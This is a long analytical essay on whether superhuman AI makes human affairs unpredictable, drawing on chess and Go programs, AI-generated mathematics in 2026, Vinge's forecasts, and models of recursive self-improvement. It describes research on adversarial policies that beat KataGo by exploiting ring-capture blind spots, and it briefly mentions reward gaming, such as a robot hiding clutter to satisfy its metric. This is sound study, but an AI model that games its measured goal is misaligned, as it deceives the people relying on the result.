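The chess example gives the most precise result in this debate, but it is an unusually favourable case. Both players want to win, the rules never change, and we know in advance which final positions count as wins. Human affairs differ from chess in ways that affect the calculation.

The confident predictions in the table come from mismatches in strength. If two superhuman players have equal ratings, our uncertainty about the winner rises back to one bit. With ten equally matched contenders, it is about 3.3 bits. So in a world with many superhuman minds of similar power, it could be hard to predict who would win, which is what people care about. We could still predict that an unaided human who opposed them would lose.

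Bostrom thought that a large group of competing agents would be predictable in another way, because economic rationality would shape some of their behaviour. We can expect traders to buy where a good is cheap and sell where it is expensive without knowing why they want money. Yudkowsky had already rejected such arguments in a 1998 comment, asking whether there would still be conflicting goals, scarce resources or more than one agent after the singularity, since economics would not apply without them. His doubt is fair for the far future, but it assumes that superhuman minds would merge or agree. If they stay separate and want the same limited resources, Bostrom's reasoning seems safer.

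Unknown goals are a bigger obstacle to prediction. For a single powerful agent, a forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainty about what the agent wants and the uncertainty about what will happen given what it wants. Greater competence reduces only the second part. If we think eight goals are equally likely, each leads to a different world, and the agent is certain to achieve whichever one it has, we are left with three bits of uncertainty that no increase in its intelligence will reduce. More power can even make the outcome harder to predict. A weak agent with unknown goals will probably change the world little, so we can forecast as if it didn't exist, but a strong one may take the world in any direction.

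An agent's side effects are hard to predict even when its goal is known. If you predict that Kasparov will win a chess game, the game could still end in any of an enormous number of positions that have almost nothing in common except that he wins. You can infer very little from his skill about whether a particular pawn will survive. Knowing an agent's goals helps you predict the things it is trying to control, and other things only to the extent that they help or hinder it. Whether humans could foresee their own fate would therefore depend on whether superhuman minds had goals concerning humans or needed something humans have.

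Superhuman machines might not need much, and they might occupy a niche that humans barely use. Nielsen compared the relationship to that between people and bacteria, each of which has a good claim to dominate the Earth in its own way. In the areas of life the machines left alone, people would be as predictable as they are now, so U1 would be false or only partly true. Vinge thought such coexistence plausible, but added that the most capable minds might move elsewhere and leave "second and third rate superhumans" in our part of the world.

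We also know how good Kasparov is because he has played many games. The first superintelligence would have no comparable record, and its behaviour while it was weaker might be a poor guide to what it would want or do later. A forecaster would have to learn its goals and abilities from how people built it. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write that someone who cannot predict a smarter agent's actions may still be able to foresee the consequences of running it by inspecting its design. But this works only if a human can find the agent's goals in the design.

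## Evidence from chess, Go and mathematics

Programs have played chess and Go far better than any person for years, and in 2026 an AI model began to produce proofs for research problems that specialists had failed to solve. These cases provide evidence on some claims about superior minds. The evidence concerns four abilities that a person can have separately: predicting what a program will do next, predicting how the game will end, understanding afterwards why the program's choice was good, and predicting how the program will affect people in its field.

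### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every free point next to it. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one that proposes moves and one that estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained it on thousands of games between human experts, then had it play against versions of itself.

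In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in a match in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game, which helped it win, was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that players thought the operator might have made a mistake.

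According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated the chance of a human playing move 37 as 1 in 10,000. This was an estimate of human play, not of AlphaGo's own chance of playing the move, and AlphaGo chose it despite the low figure. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey explains that the search must have given the move a very high value to outweigh so low a starting probability. For a forecaster who expected AlphaGo to play like a strong human, the surprise would have been about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000), compared with 1.58 bits per move for the onlooker in the chess example.

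Move 37 is famous because it was so unusual, so it tells us little about how often a superhuman program surprises experts. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives a better estimate. It compares more than 5.8 million moves by professionals with the choices of KataGo, a freely available superhuman program. About 40 per cent of the human moves were the ones KataGo preferred, so a professional who guessed that KataGo would play the same move he would have been right about that often. Some of those moves were presumably obvious, but the figure still shows that a much better player is predictable some of the time.

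The winner was far easier to predict. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while DeepMind measured AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned only by playing itself, at 5,185. By the Elo formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. So far, the record fits Yudkowsky's argument about Kasparov.

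### How weaker players beat KataGo

The exception came in 2022, when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Each of these adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the response, but it could not see the network's internal workings.

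The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against an unrepaired KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

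This adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent these results, because they put every player on a single scale. A forecaster who knew KataGo's rating and knew that it was trained to win would have predicted an easy victory for it and been wrong nearly every time. KataGo's own forecasts were no better. For most of a typical game it put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and its estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

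One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the same way without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. In these games a human foresaw the blunder and the result better than the superhuman program did, which does not fit well with the comparison of people to goldfish. KataGo was stronger on average across the positions that normally arise, but an ability of that kind can have flaws that a much weaker mind can find and exploit.

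The flaw was hard to find, though. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, anyone exploiting it. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and required an opponent that stayed the same over many games. People could not count on a new kind of mind to stay unchanged for that long.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning from each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, to see whether the old type caused the weakness. Each defended program lost to adversaries trained specifically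 against it, and the vision transformer also lost to the ring attack.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
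| May 2024, trained on newer attacks too | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences stopped the attacks KataGo had trained against, and new attacks usually won less often when it searched more. But even with a great many examples, KataGo did not reliably learn how to avoid losing a ring, which a person can explain to a novice in a few sentences. Most of the new attacks that worked dependably used rings again, with a different size or shape. After two rounds of defence and attack, a forecaster could reasonably have bet that some ring attack would beat the next version, without knowing which one.

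### Understanding a move afterwards

Move 37 was mysterious at first, but Silver says that players now regard it as reasonable, and that professionals study the corner patterns that AlphaGo Zero invented. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberate attempt to help people learn from a program in this way. The researchers searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without any human games, for ideas that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to some of the best players alive.

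AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. When AlphaZero plans, it compares the line of play it prefers with worse ones, so they looked for the simplest vector v that separates the two at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for all t.

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most of them at zero. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero rarely found the right moves by itself but could learn them from examples. They also required that the activations from AlphaZero's own games account for the concept better than those from human games.

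Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's answers and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each of them improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lessons and 47 per cent after them. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. In one puzzle a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved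 none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

This is some support for Hanson's view that humans can acquire concepts they lack, even without a willing and honest explainer, since the researchers extracted the ideas from a program that could not explain anything. Even after the lessons, though, the four grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world, missed more than half the puzzles. The sample was also tiny, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may partly have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general, though they think players at this level do that anyway. Because the researchers kept only the concepts that another program could learn from examples, the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would be beyond any human.

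### What happened to the players

After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that players felt sadness but were also enthusiastic about the new style, that authors wrote books on the new theory, and that the publicity brought new interest in the game.

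Shin and colleagues measured the quality of professional Go play between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's choice. The quality of decisions changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. They also recorded when each game first reached a sequence of moves that nobody in the database had played before, and this point began to come earlier.

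New moves also got better. Before superhuman programs, the move that broke with precedent was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, holding the player and the stage of the game constant. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

Players might have memorised the programs' moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues separately examined moves that differed from KataGo's choice, moves made just after an opponent had left KataGo's preferred line, and moves 21 to 50, by which stage almost every game is new. The quality of play rose in all three cases. The study leaves open whether new moves caused the improvement or only accompanied it. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports the view that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such programs,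 did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one affects the others. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this interdependence was fairly stable until 2007. It began to rise after 2008, when programs were still far from superhuman, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. So AlphaGo probably accelerated a change that had already begun. Both studies also rely on KataGo to evaluate positions, and a player who had learned to imitate KataGo would score well even where its evaluations are wrong. Because KataGo is so much stronger than people, this is probably a small problem outside positions with rings.

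None of these studies collected forecasts in advance, so they cannot show whether anyone could have predicted the effect on players, but they do suggest what a good forecast would have needed. A forecaster who knew every move AlphaGo would make would still not have known that someone would release a strong program for free in 2017, or that professionals would study it eagerly. Knowing how chess players had responded to chess computers might have helped more. This counts against the premise that forecasters must model the thinking of the superior mind (U2), but only for a mind like AlphaGo's. AlphaGo had no aims concerning the players, and people made every decision about the future of Go.

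### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a better test of whether people can follow a machine's ideas, because a proof is supposed to be an explanation that compels agreement. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s.

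Where the model proved an existing conjecture, people had already predicted the result but lacked a proof. Mathematicians' expectations can also be wrong. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Human readers have to check the rest, and they quickly found faults. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an independent advisory group of mathematicians said that the collection solves hundreds of open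 questions, but the group has not endorsed the findings. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) accepts that many of the claimed results are correct but is sceptical of larger claims about AI.

With Lean, mathematicians can be sure that a theorem is correct even if nobody has followed its proof, provided they have checked that the formal statement means what they intended. Klainerman illustrates the difference between correctness and understanding with equations of the fifth degree or higher. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves them. Évariste Galois later showed why, by relating the question to the symmetries of the solutions, and his theory changed algebra while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks that a machine which succeeds by going through a vast number of cases may show us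 that a result is true without showing why. Humans already write proofs that are hard to follow. Klainerman's own work with colleagues on the stability of black holes runs to well over two thousand pages.

So far the evidence favours Hanson, but it comes from an easy test. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results in a paper of nearly 250 pages. According to Scientific American, specialists read it and complained within days that two of the most exciting results used recent human ideas without proper credit. They evidently understood the arguments well enough to recognise their sources. But those ideas were human, and the paper was written in human notation. Hanson's claim concerns concepts that no human has had, and the paper may contain few of them if Klainerman is right that AI has not yet shown it can invent new concepts and theories.

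The speed at which machines produce proofs may matter more than how strange the proofs are. The model spent the equivalent of a few hours on a typical result, and experts often need months or years to review a major one. If that difference persists, unread proofs will accumulate even if a specialist with enough time could follow each of them. People who have to act on a machine's reasoning may benefit little from understanding it two years later.

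### Why games are weak evidence about societies

AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself for 40 days and became superhuman. This worked because the rules of Go let a computer simulate the game exactly and score every result. Nobody can replay an election or a recession millions of times under slightly different conditions, so superhuman skill at Go is poor evidence that a program could become equally dominant in politics. If the program had a smaller advantage in politics, people might find its moves less baffling, but they would also have less reason to be confident that it would succeed.

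Success is also easier to define in a game. The makers of a Go program want it to win, and that is exactly its goal. Outside games, makers usually have to specify something they can measure, and Dharna and colleagues collected cases in which programs achieved the measured goal in ways nobody intended. In their illustration, a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cupboards. Someone who knew the robot's goal and competence could predict that the clutter would disappear and still be badly wrong about the state of the house. Unlike the pieces in a game, governments and companies also react to forecasts about themselves.

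These differences weaken the reassuring evidence from games more than the discouraging evidence, because the confident predictions about who wins depend on the favourable conditions of a game, while KataGo failed despite them. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be one of the easiest places to make a program reliable: the program is far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. A forecaster who trusts a system's past record should expect to be wrong more often in a less orderly setting, where people can gain money or power by looking for its weaknesses.

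## How forecasts about AI and society have turned out

The unpredictability claim is about forecasts of human affairs, so people's record of making such forecasts bears on it more directly than any game does. That record includes several predictions in Vinge's 1993 essay that are specific enough to grade. He revisited them in talks and articles for years afterwards.

### Vinge's predictions so far

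In 1993, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but it had not arrived by 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has four years left. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) described creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", which no system does as of 2026. The model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts proves results that specialists had tried and failed to prove, but OpenAI reports that its own research still needs human steering, as Li, Gao and colleagues note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026).

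Vinge's range is less informative than it looks, because it covers twenty-five years and "surprised" could mean odds of one in five or one in fifty. But he did commit to a year. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Good, for example, had thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Müller and Bostrom remark in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that predictions about AI tend to cluster around twenty-five years ahead, no matter when people are asked. Vinge stood by 2030 in 2003, in 2008, in a 2009 interview that Boing Boing reported in *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009), and again in 2010. Because he kept the same date, his forecast can be proved wrong, unlike one that is always a generation away.

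He also expected automation to take over increasingly skilled jobs, leaving productive work to an ever smaller elite, until technological unemployment arrived. Machines have clearly taken on more skilled work, as he predicted. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of agent runtime for every human working day in its research organisation by mid-August 2026, and its staff were delegating more complex tasks. But runtime doesn't measure how many people lost their work, so the prediction about job losses remains open.

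The prediction that ideas would spread ever faster is harder to assess, because Vinge's only evidence of their speed was his own impression. When he began writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age. His most famous idea, the singularity, spread more slowly than that. It appeared in print in 1983, and the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted a special report to it, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), twenty-five years later. The idea has nevertheless become commonplace before the event, as he predicted.

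Vinge thought that the Internet was advancing fastest of the projects he listed for amplifying human intelligence, and that it might bring on the singularity before anything else. He was right that people in 1993 greatly underestimated it. His forecast that it might bring on the singularity is almost impossible to refute. In his essay for the 2008 report, he conceded that if humanity and its networks together became a superhuman being, people could still argue about whether anything had happened. The machines that now come nearest to superhuman ability are AI models trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the Internet, so the Internet has mattered more as a source of training text than as an intelligence in its own right. His view that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI looks wrong so far.

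Vinge proposed human and computer chess teams rather than predicting them. By 2003 Kasparov had developed matches between computer-assisted players, though as far as Vinge knew, ordinary tournaments still excluded such teams. Vinge hoped that a team would play better than a program alone. That gets harder as programs improve, since a much weaker partner will rarely have a better move to suggest. A human might still be useful, though. In the KataGo experiments, a partner who could recognise a threatened ring of stones would have saved the Go program from defeats it failed to predict.

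### Vinge's second thoughts

Vinge wrote in 2003, in comments reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), that his original essay had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, which is that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain but never manage to organise the parts. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best software can do grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If so, each doubling of hardware power improves software by the same fixed amount. Thirty doublings would multiply hardware power by about a billion but improve software by only thirty equal steps, so an exponential trend in chips would produce steady, unexciting progress.

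He named two developments to watch, large software projects and the use of biological ideas in massively parallel systems. The second turned out to matter more. He had feared that people would never master the "teaching" of machines, but engineers now do something like teaching when they train a neural network on examples instead of writing out its rules.

In 2007 Vinge gave a talk on the possibility that the singularity would not happen, and his notes for it are titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). He described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which only software engineers could create software and ever larger projects failed too badly for any amount of money to hide. Buyers would lose interest in faster hardware because nobody could exploit it, so manufacturers would stop improving it before they reached any physical limit. By 2040, elderly nerds would be asking where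 the singularity was. The evidence from 2026 suggests he had little reason to worry about this. OpenAI's coding agents already do some of the work he thought might remain with engineers, and in its report OpenAI cites growing computing power as one reason its research has sped up.

In the talk, Vinge also described three futures without superhuman minds: a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age, and a cycle of collapse and recovery, which he thought much more plausible than the golden age. He sketched these over tens of thousands of years, whereas he said a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. But he repeatedly said "Who knows?" even about these futures. He explained that people have only one history to observe, while a doctor can compare thousands of patients. This is a reason to doubt any long forecast, with or without superhuman intelligence.

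Vinge did not change his mind in either the comments or the talk, and he still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. In the 2008 essay he stood by 2030, again assuming no catastrophe, but after citing the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of extrapolating from trends, he warned that "using trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment". He had based his 1993 dates largely on the hardware trend, so by 2008 he was keeping the date while rejecting the kind of argument he had used to reach it. He now said only that trends raise the possibility of a singularity, which is easier to defend but doesn't support a particular date.

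### The curve that reached infinity

The best example of such embarrassment is a forecast about population, not machines. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years and found that it had grown faster than exponentially. They fitted a curve on which population is inversely proportional to the time left before a fixed date.

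On such a curve, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were 66 years left, so the next doubling should have taken 33 years, then about 16, then about 8, with infinitely many doublings before the end date. Starting from roughly three billion people in 1960, the curve gives six billion in 1993 and about 200 billion one year before the end. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. The United Nations expects a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Correio do Estado reports in *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

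Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) explains that the date marked the point where von Foerster's equation stopped giving physically reasonable results, and that the paper was a warning about a trend societies could choose to change. He did not expect an infinite number of people. In the 1970s and 1980s, his curve was closer to the truth than many demographers' projections, and real growth fell behind it only around 1993.

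A forecaster who judged the equation by its record would therefore have trusted it most just before it failed. Its early success showed little about how it would do later, because until 1993 the curve required only one doubling of the population in 33 years, which was achievable. From about May 2025 it required a doubling in under nine months, less time than a pregnancy takes. Anyone could have worked out in 1960 that population growth would fall behind the curve before then, but could not have used the equation to predict when, or that the cause would be couples choosing to have fewer children as they moved to cities and gained access to education. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

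So the date at which such a curve becomes infinite is best read as the latest time by which the model must have failed. The same caution applies to similar curves fitted to AI. Pregnancy does not limit the growth of AI, but other delays might. Li and colleagues prove that in their models of delayed feedback, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date if there is any fixed delay before an improvement starts to speed up further research. Capability can still grow extraordinarily fast, and the result does not rule out Vinge's claim, which does not require any quantity to become infinite.

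### Does the date become clearer as it approaches?

Li and colleagues studied a model in which the date of an intelligence explosion becomes only partly clear as it approaches. Improvements arrive at random times, and each one multiplies ability by the same factor. Because better systems do research faster, each expected wait is shorter than the one before by a fixed ratio q. The waits add up to a finite total, at which point the model breaks down.

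If we measure time in units of the current expected wait, the expected remaining time is 1/(1 − q) and its variance is 1/(1 − q²). The standard deviation, as a share of the expected remaining time, is then

√((1 − q)/(1 + q)).

This share depends only on q, so it is the same at every stage of the explosion. With the strength of feedback that Li and colleagues use for illustration, it comes to:

| Effect of each improvement on ability | q | Typical error, as a share of the expected remaining time |
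|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 0.996 | 4% |
| Adds 10% | 0.964 | 14% |
| Doubles it | 0.763 | 37% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 0.407 | 65% |

Suppose each improvement doubles ability and the explosion is expected in 19 months. The typical error is about seven months. When the expected wait has fallen to one month, the typical error is about eleven days, which is still a little over a third of the wait. Whether that is good enough depends on how fast people can act. A parliament that needs a year to pass a law gets little from a more precise forecast that comes only a month ahead.

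The acceleration would also be hard to notice early. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer must see to distinguish steadily shortening waits between them from constant ones. If each improvement adds 10 per cent and the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error, their formula gives about 29. By then about two-thirds of the expected time would have passed. Real observers would do worse, since they see only papers, products and incomplete test results.

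All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the strength of the feedback. If she thinks it might be only barely strong enough for an explosion, her probability of waiting longer than a time t falls no faster than 1/t. Her expected wait is then infinite, even if she is certain that the explosion will come eventually, though she can still sensibly name a median date. Li and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration and not a measurement of AI, but it explains why a few very late answers can make the average of a set of forecasts meaningless.

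### What researchers expected

The same problem appears in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The average answer, 2081, was later than the median, 2040, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000.

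Survey respondents also estimated, assuming such a machine exists, the chance that another machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, or within thirty. This is the closest the survey comes to asking about an intelligence explosion.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
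| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75 per cent depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. More than two-fifths of the replies came from people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who are committed to the view that AI research should aim for it. The most cited authors put the chance at no better than even, and 71 of the 100 did not reply. Researchers who find the topic silly are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so those who did not reply may be more sceptical still. Participants at the two sets of conferences also knew Müller and Bostrom as organisers.

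The survey question was only about how soon superintelligence would follow, so a respondent could expect it within thirty years through the continued work of human engineers, without any runaway. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume no major disruption of science, so the dates are conditional on peace and stability. They also left out those who answered "never". For the 90 per cent date, that was 28 people, about a sixth of the total, and including them would have made the median later than 2075. Respondents gave only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. Vinge, by contrast, suggested in 2008 that one successful experiment might transform the world within hours, citing the speed of a computer worm and the rise of humans among the animals. Gizmodo quotes him in *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*.

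Müller and Bostrom collected older polls that can now be compared with events. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported in 1973, 17 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence in twenty years, which was much too early. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41 per cent of voters thought that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would. Participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence might be expected to be optimists, yet the 21 who were polled gave 2030 as the median date for an even chance that a machine could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds. Models passed that level well before 2026, when they were proving open conjectures. The same participants expected research worthy of a Nobel Prize fifteen years after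 the exam, around 2045.

Individual experts did not do obviously better. In the 2008 special report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that machines with the vision of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old might take ten years or a hundred, a range so wide that the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, doubted that a singularity would come for a long time and added, "I don't know why I feel that way."

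### Trends and their consequences

Moore's trend was a much better guide to the future than his intuition. In 1988 Moravec compared his estimate of the brain's computing power with the rate at which computers were improving, and projected that hardware for roughly human performance would be available by 2010. In 2010 Vinge judged that hardware was still on track. The forecast had held up for 22 years. But no machine of 2010 performed at anything like a human level, so people could not tell from the trend what the hardware would do or when.

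Jim Fruchterman, an engineer and entrepreneur who contributed to Zorpette and Horgan's report, argued that futurists project simple measures of progress far better than changes in human society. Von Foerster's curve shows that even a simple measure can depart from its trend when people change their behaviour. Still, a population or chip curve averages over millions of separate decisions, so most of the errors cancel. An invention or a political decision may depend on a handful of people, too few for the errors to cancel.

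It is harder to tell whether people can foresee less far ahead as AI improves. Good and some of Michie's respondents gave dates that were too early, while the 2009 conference's dates for school exams were too late. These errors are hard to compare because the forecasters answered different questions with different lead times. To show that foresight is declining, someone would have to ask comparable questions with the same lead time decade after decade and find that the errors grow. Vinge's impression of how quickly ideas became stale is suggestive, but it doesn't provide that comparison.

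AI might also help people see further ahead. People already rely on weather models that no one could calculate by hand, and they could rely on AI forecasters in the same way if these did well on questions whose answers soon become known. But Popper's argument about future discoveries applies to AI forecasters too. A good record of forecasting elections or prices a few months ahead would also be limited evidence about a world run by minds more capable than the forecaster, much as von Foerster's accuracy in 1980 was limited evidence about 2026. Vinge made a similar distinction in 2010, when asked what people had learned since 1993. He thought they might now know more about the approach to the singularity, but no more about what would follow it.

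## Whether AI speeds up its own development

The runaway claim is about the approach to the singularity, not the world after it. It rests on premise R3, that each gain in intelligence speeds up the search for the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Good and Vinge did not quantify either effect. Economists and computer scientists are now trying to, and they have something to measure because AI systems have begun to do some AI research.

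The process is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but people define the term very differently. The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham report this in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loosest definition covers almost every technology, since people have always used tools to make better tools. On a much stricter definition, the term means that AI has taken over all of its own development. R3 could be false even then, because each improvement might still be harder to make than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

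### Good's sentence as an equation

Let I stand for the intelligence of the best machine, and suppose that the speed at which it improves depends on how intelligent it already is:

dI/dt = c·I^β

The left side is the rate of improvement, and c sets the initial pace. The returns exponent β measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement, so doubling I multiplies the rate by 2^β. Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate, c·I^(β − 1). As intelligence rises, this rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, and rises if β is above 1, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. R3 amounts to the claim that β is above 1.

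Starting from I = 1, the solution for any β other than 1 is

I(t) = [1 − (β − 1)ct]^(−1/(β − 1)).

If β is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/((β − 1)c), and I becomes infinite. With c = 0.5 a year, the cases look like this:

| β | First doubling | Each later doubling | I after 2 years | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 years | 15% longer than the last | 2.5 | 32 |
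| 1 | 1.39 years | as long as the last | 2.7 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 1.29 years | 13% shorter | 3.1 | infinite, at 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.17 years | 29% shorter | 4.0 | infinite since year 4 |

A machine with β = 0.8 never has runaway growth, yet it ends the decade 32 times as intelligent as it began. It is unclear what that ratio means on the chosen scale, but it suggests that a machine could become superhuman without an intelligence explosion. After two years, an observer whose tests were accurate to about 15 per cent could hardly tell the first three cases apart.

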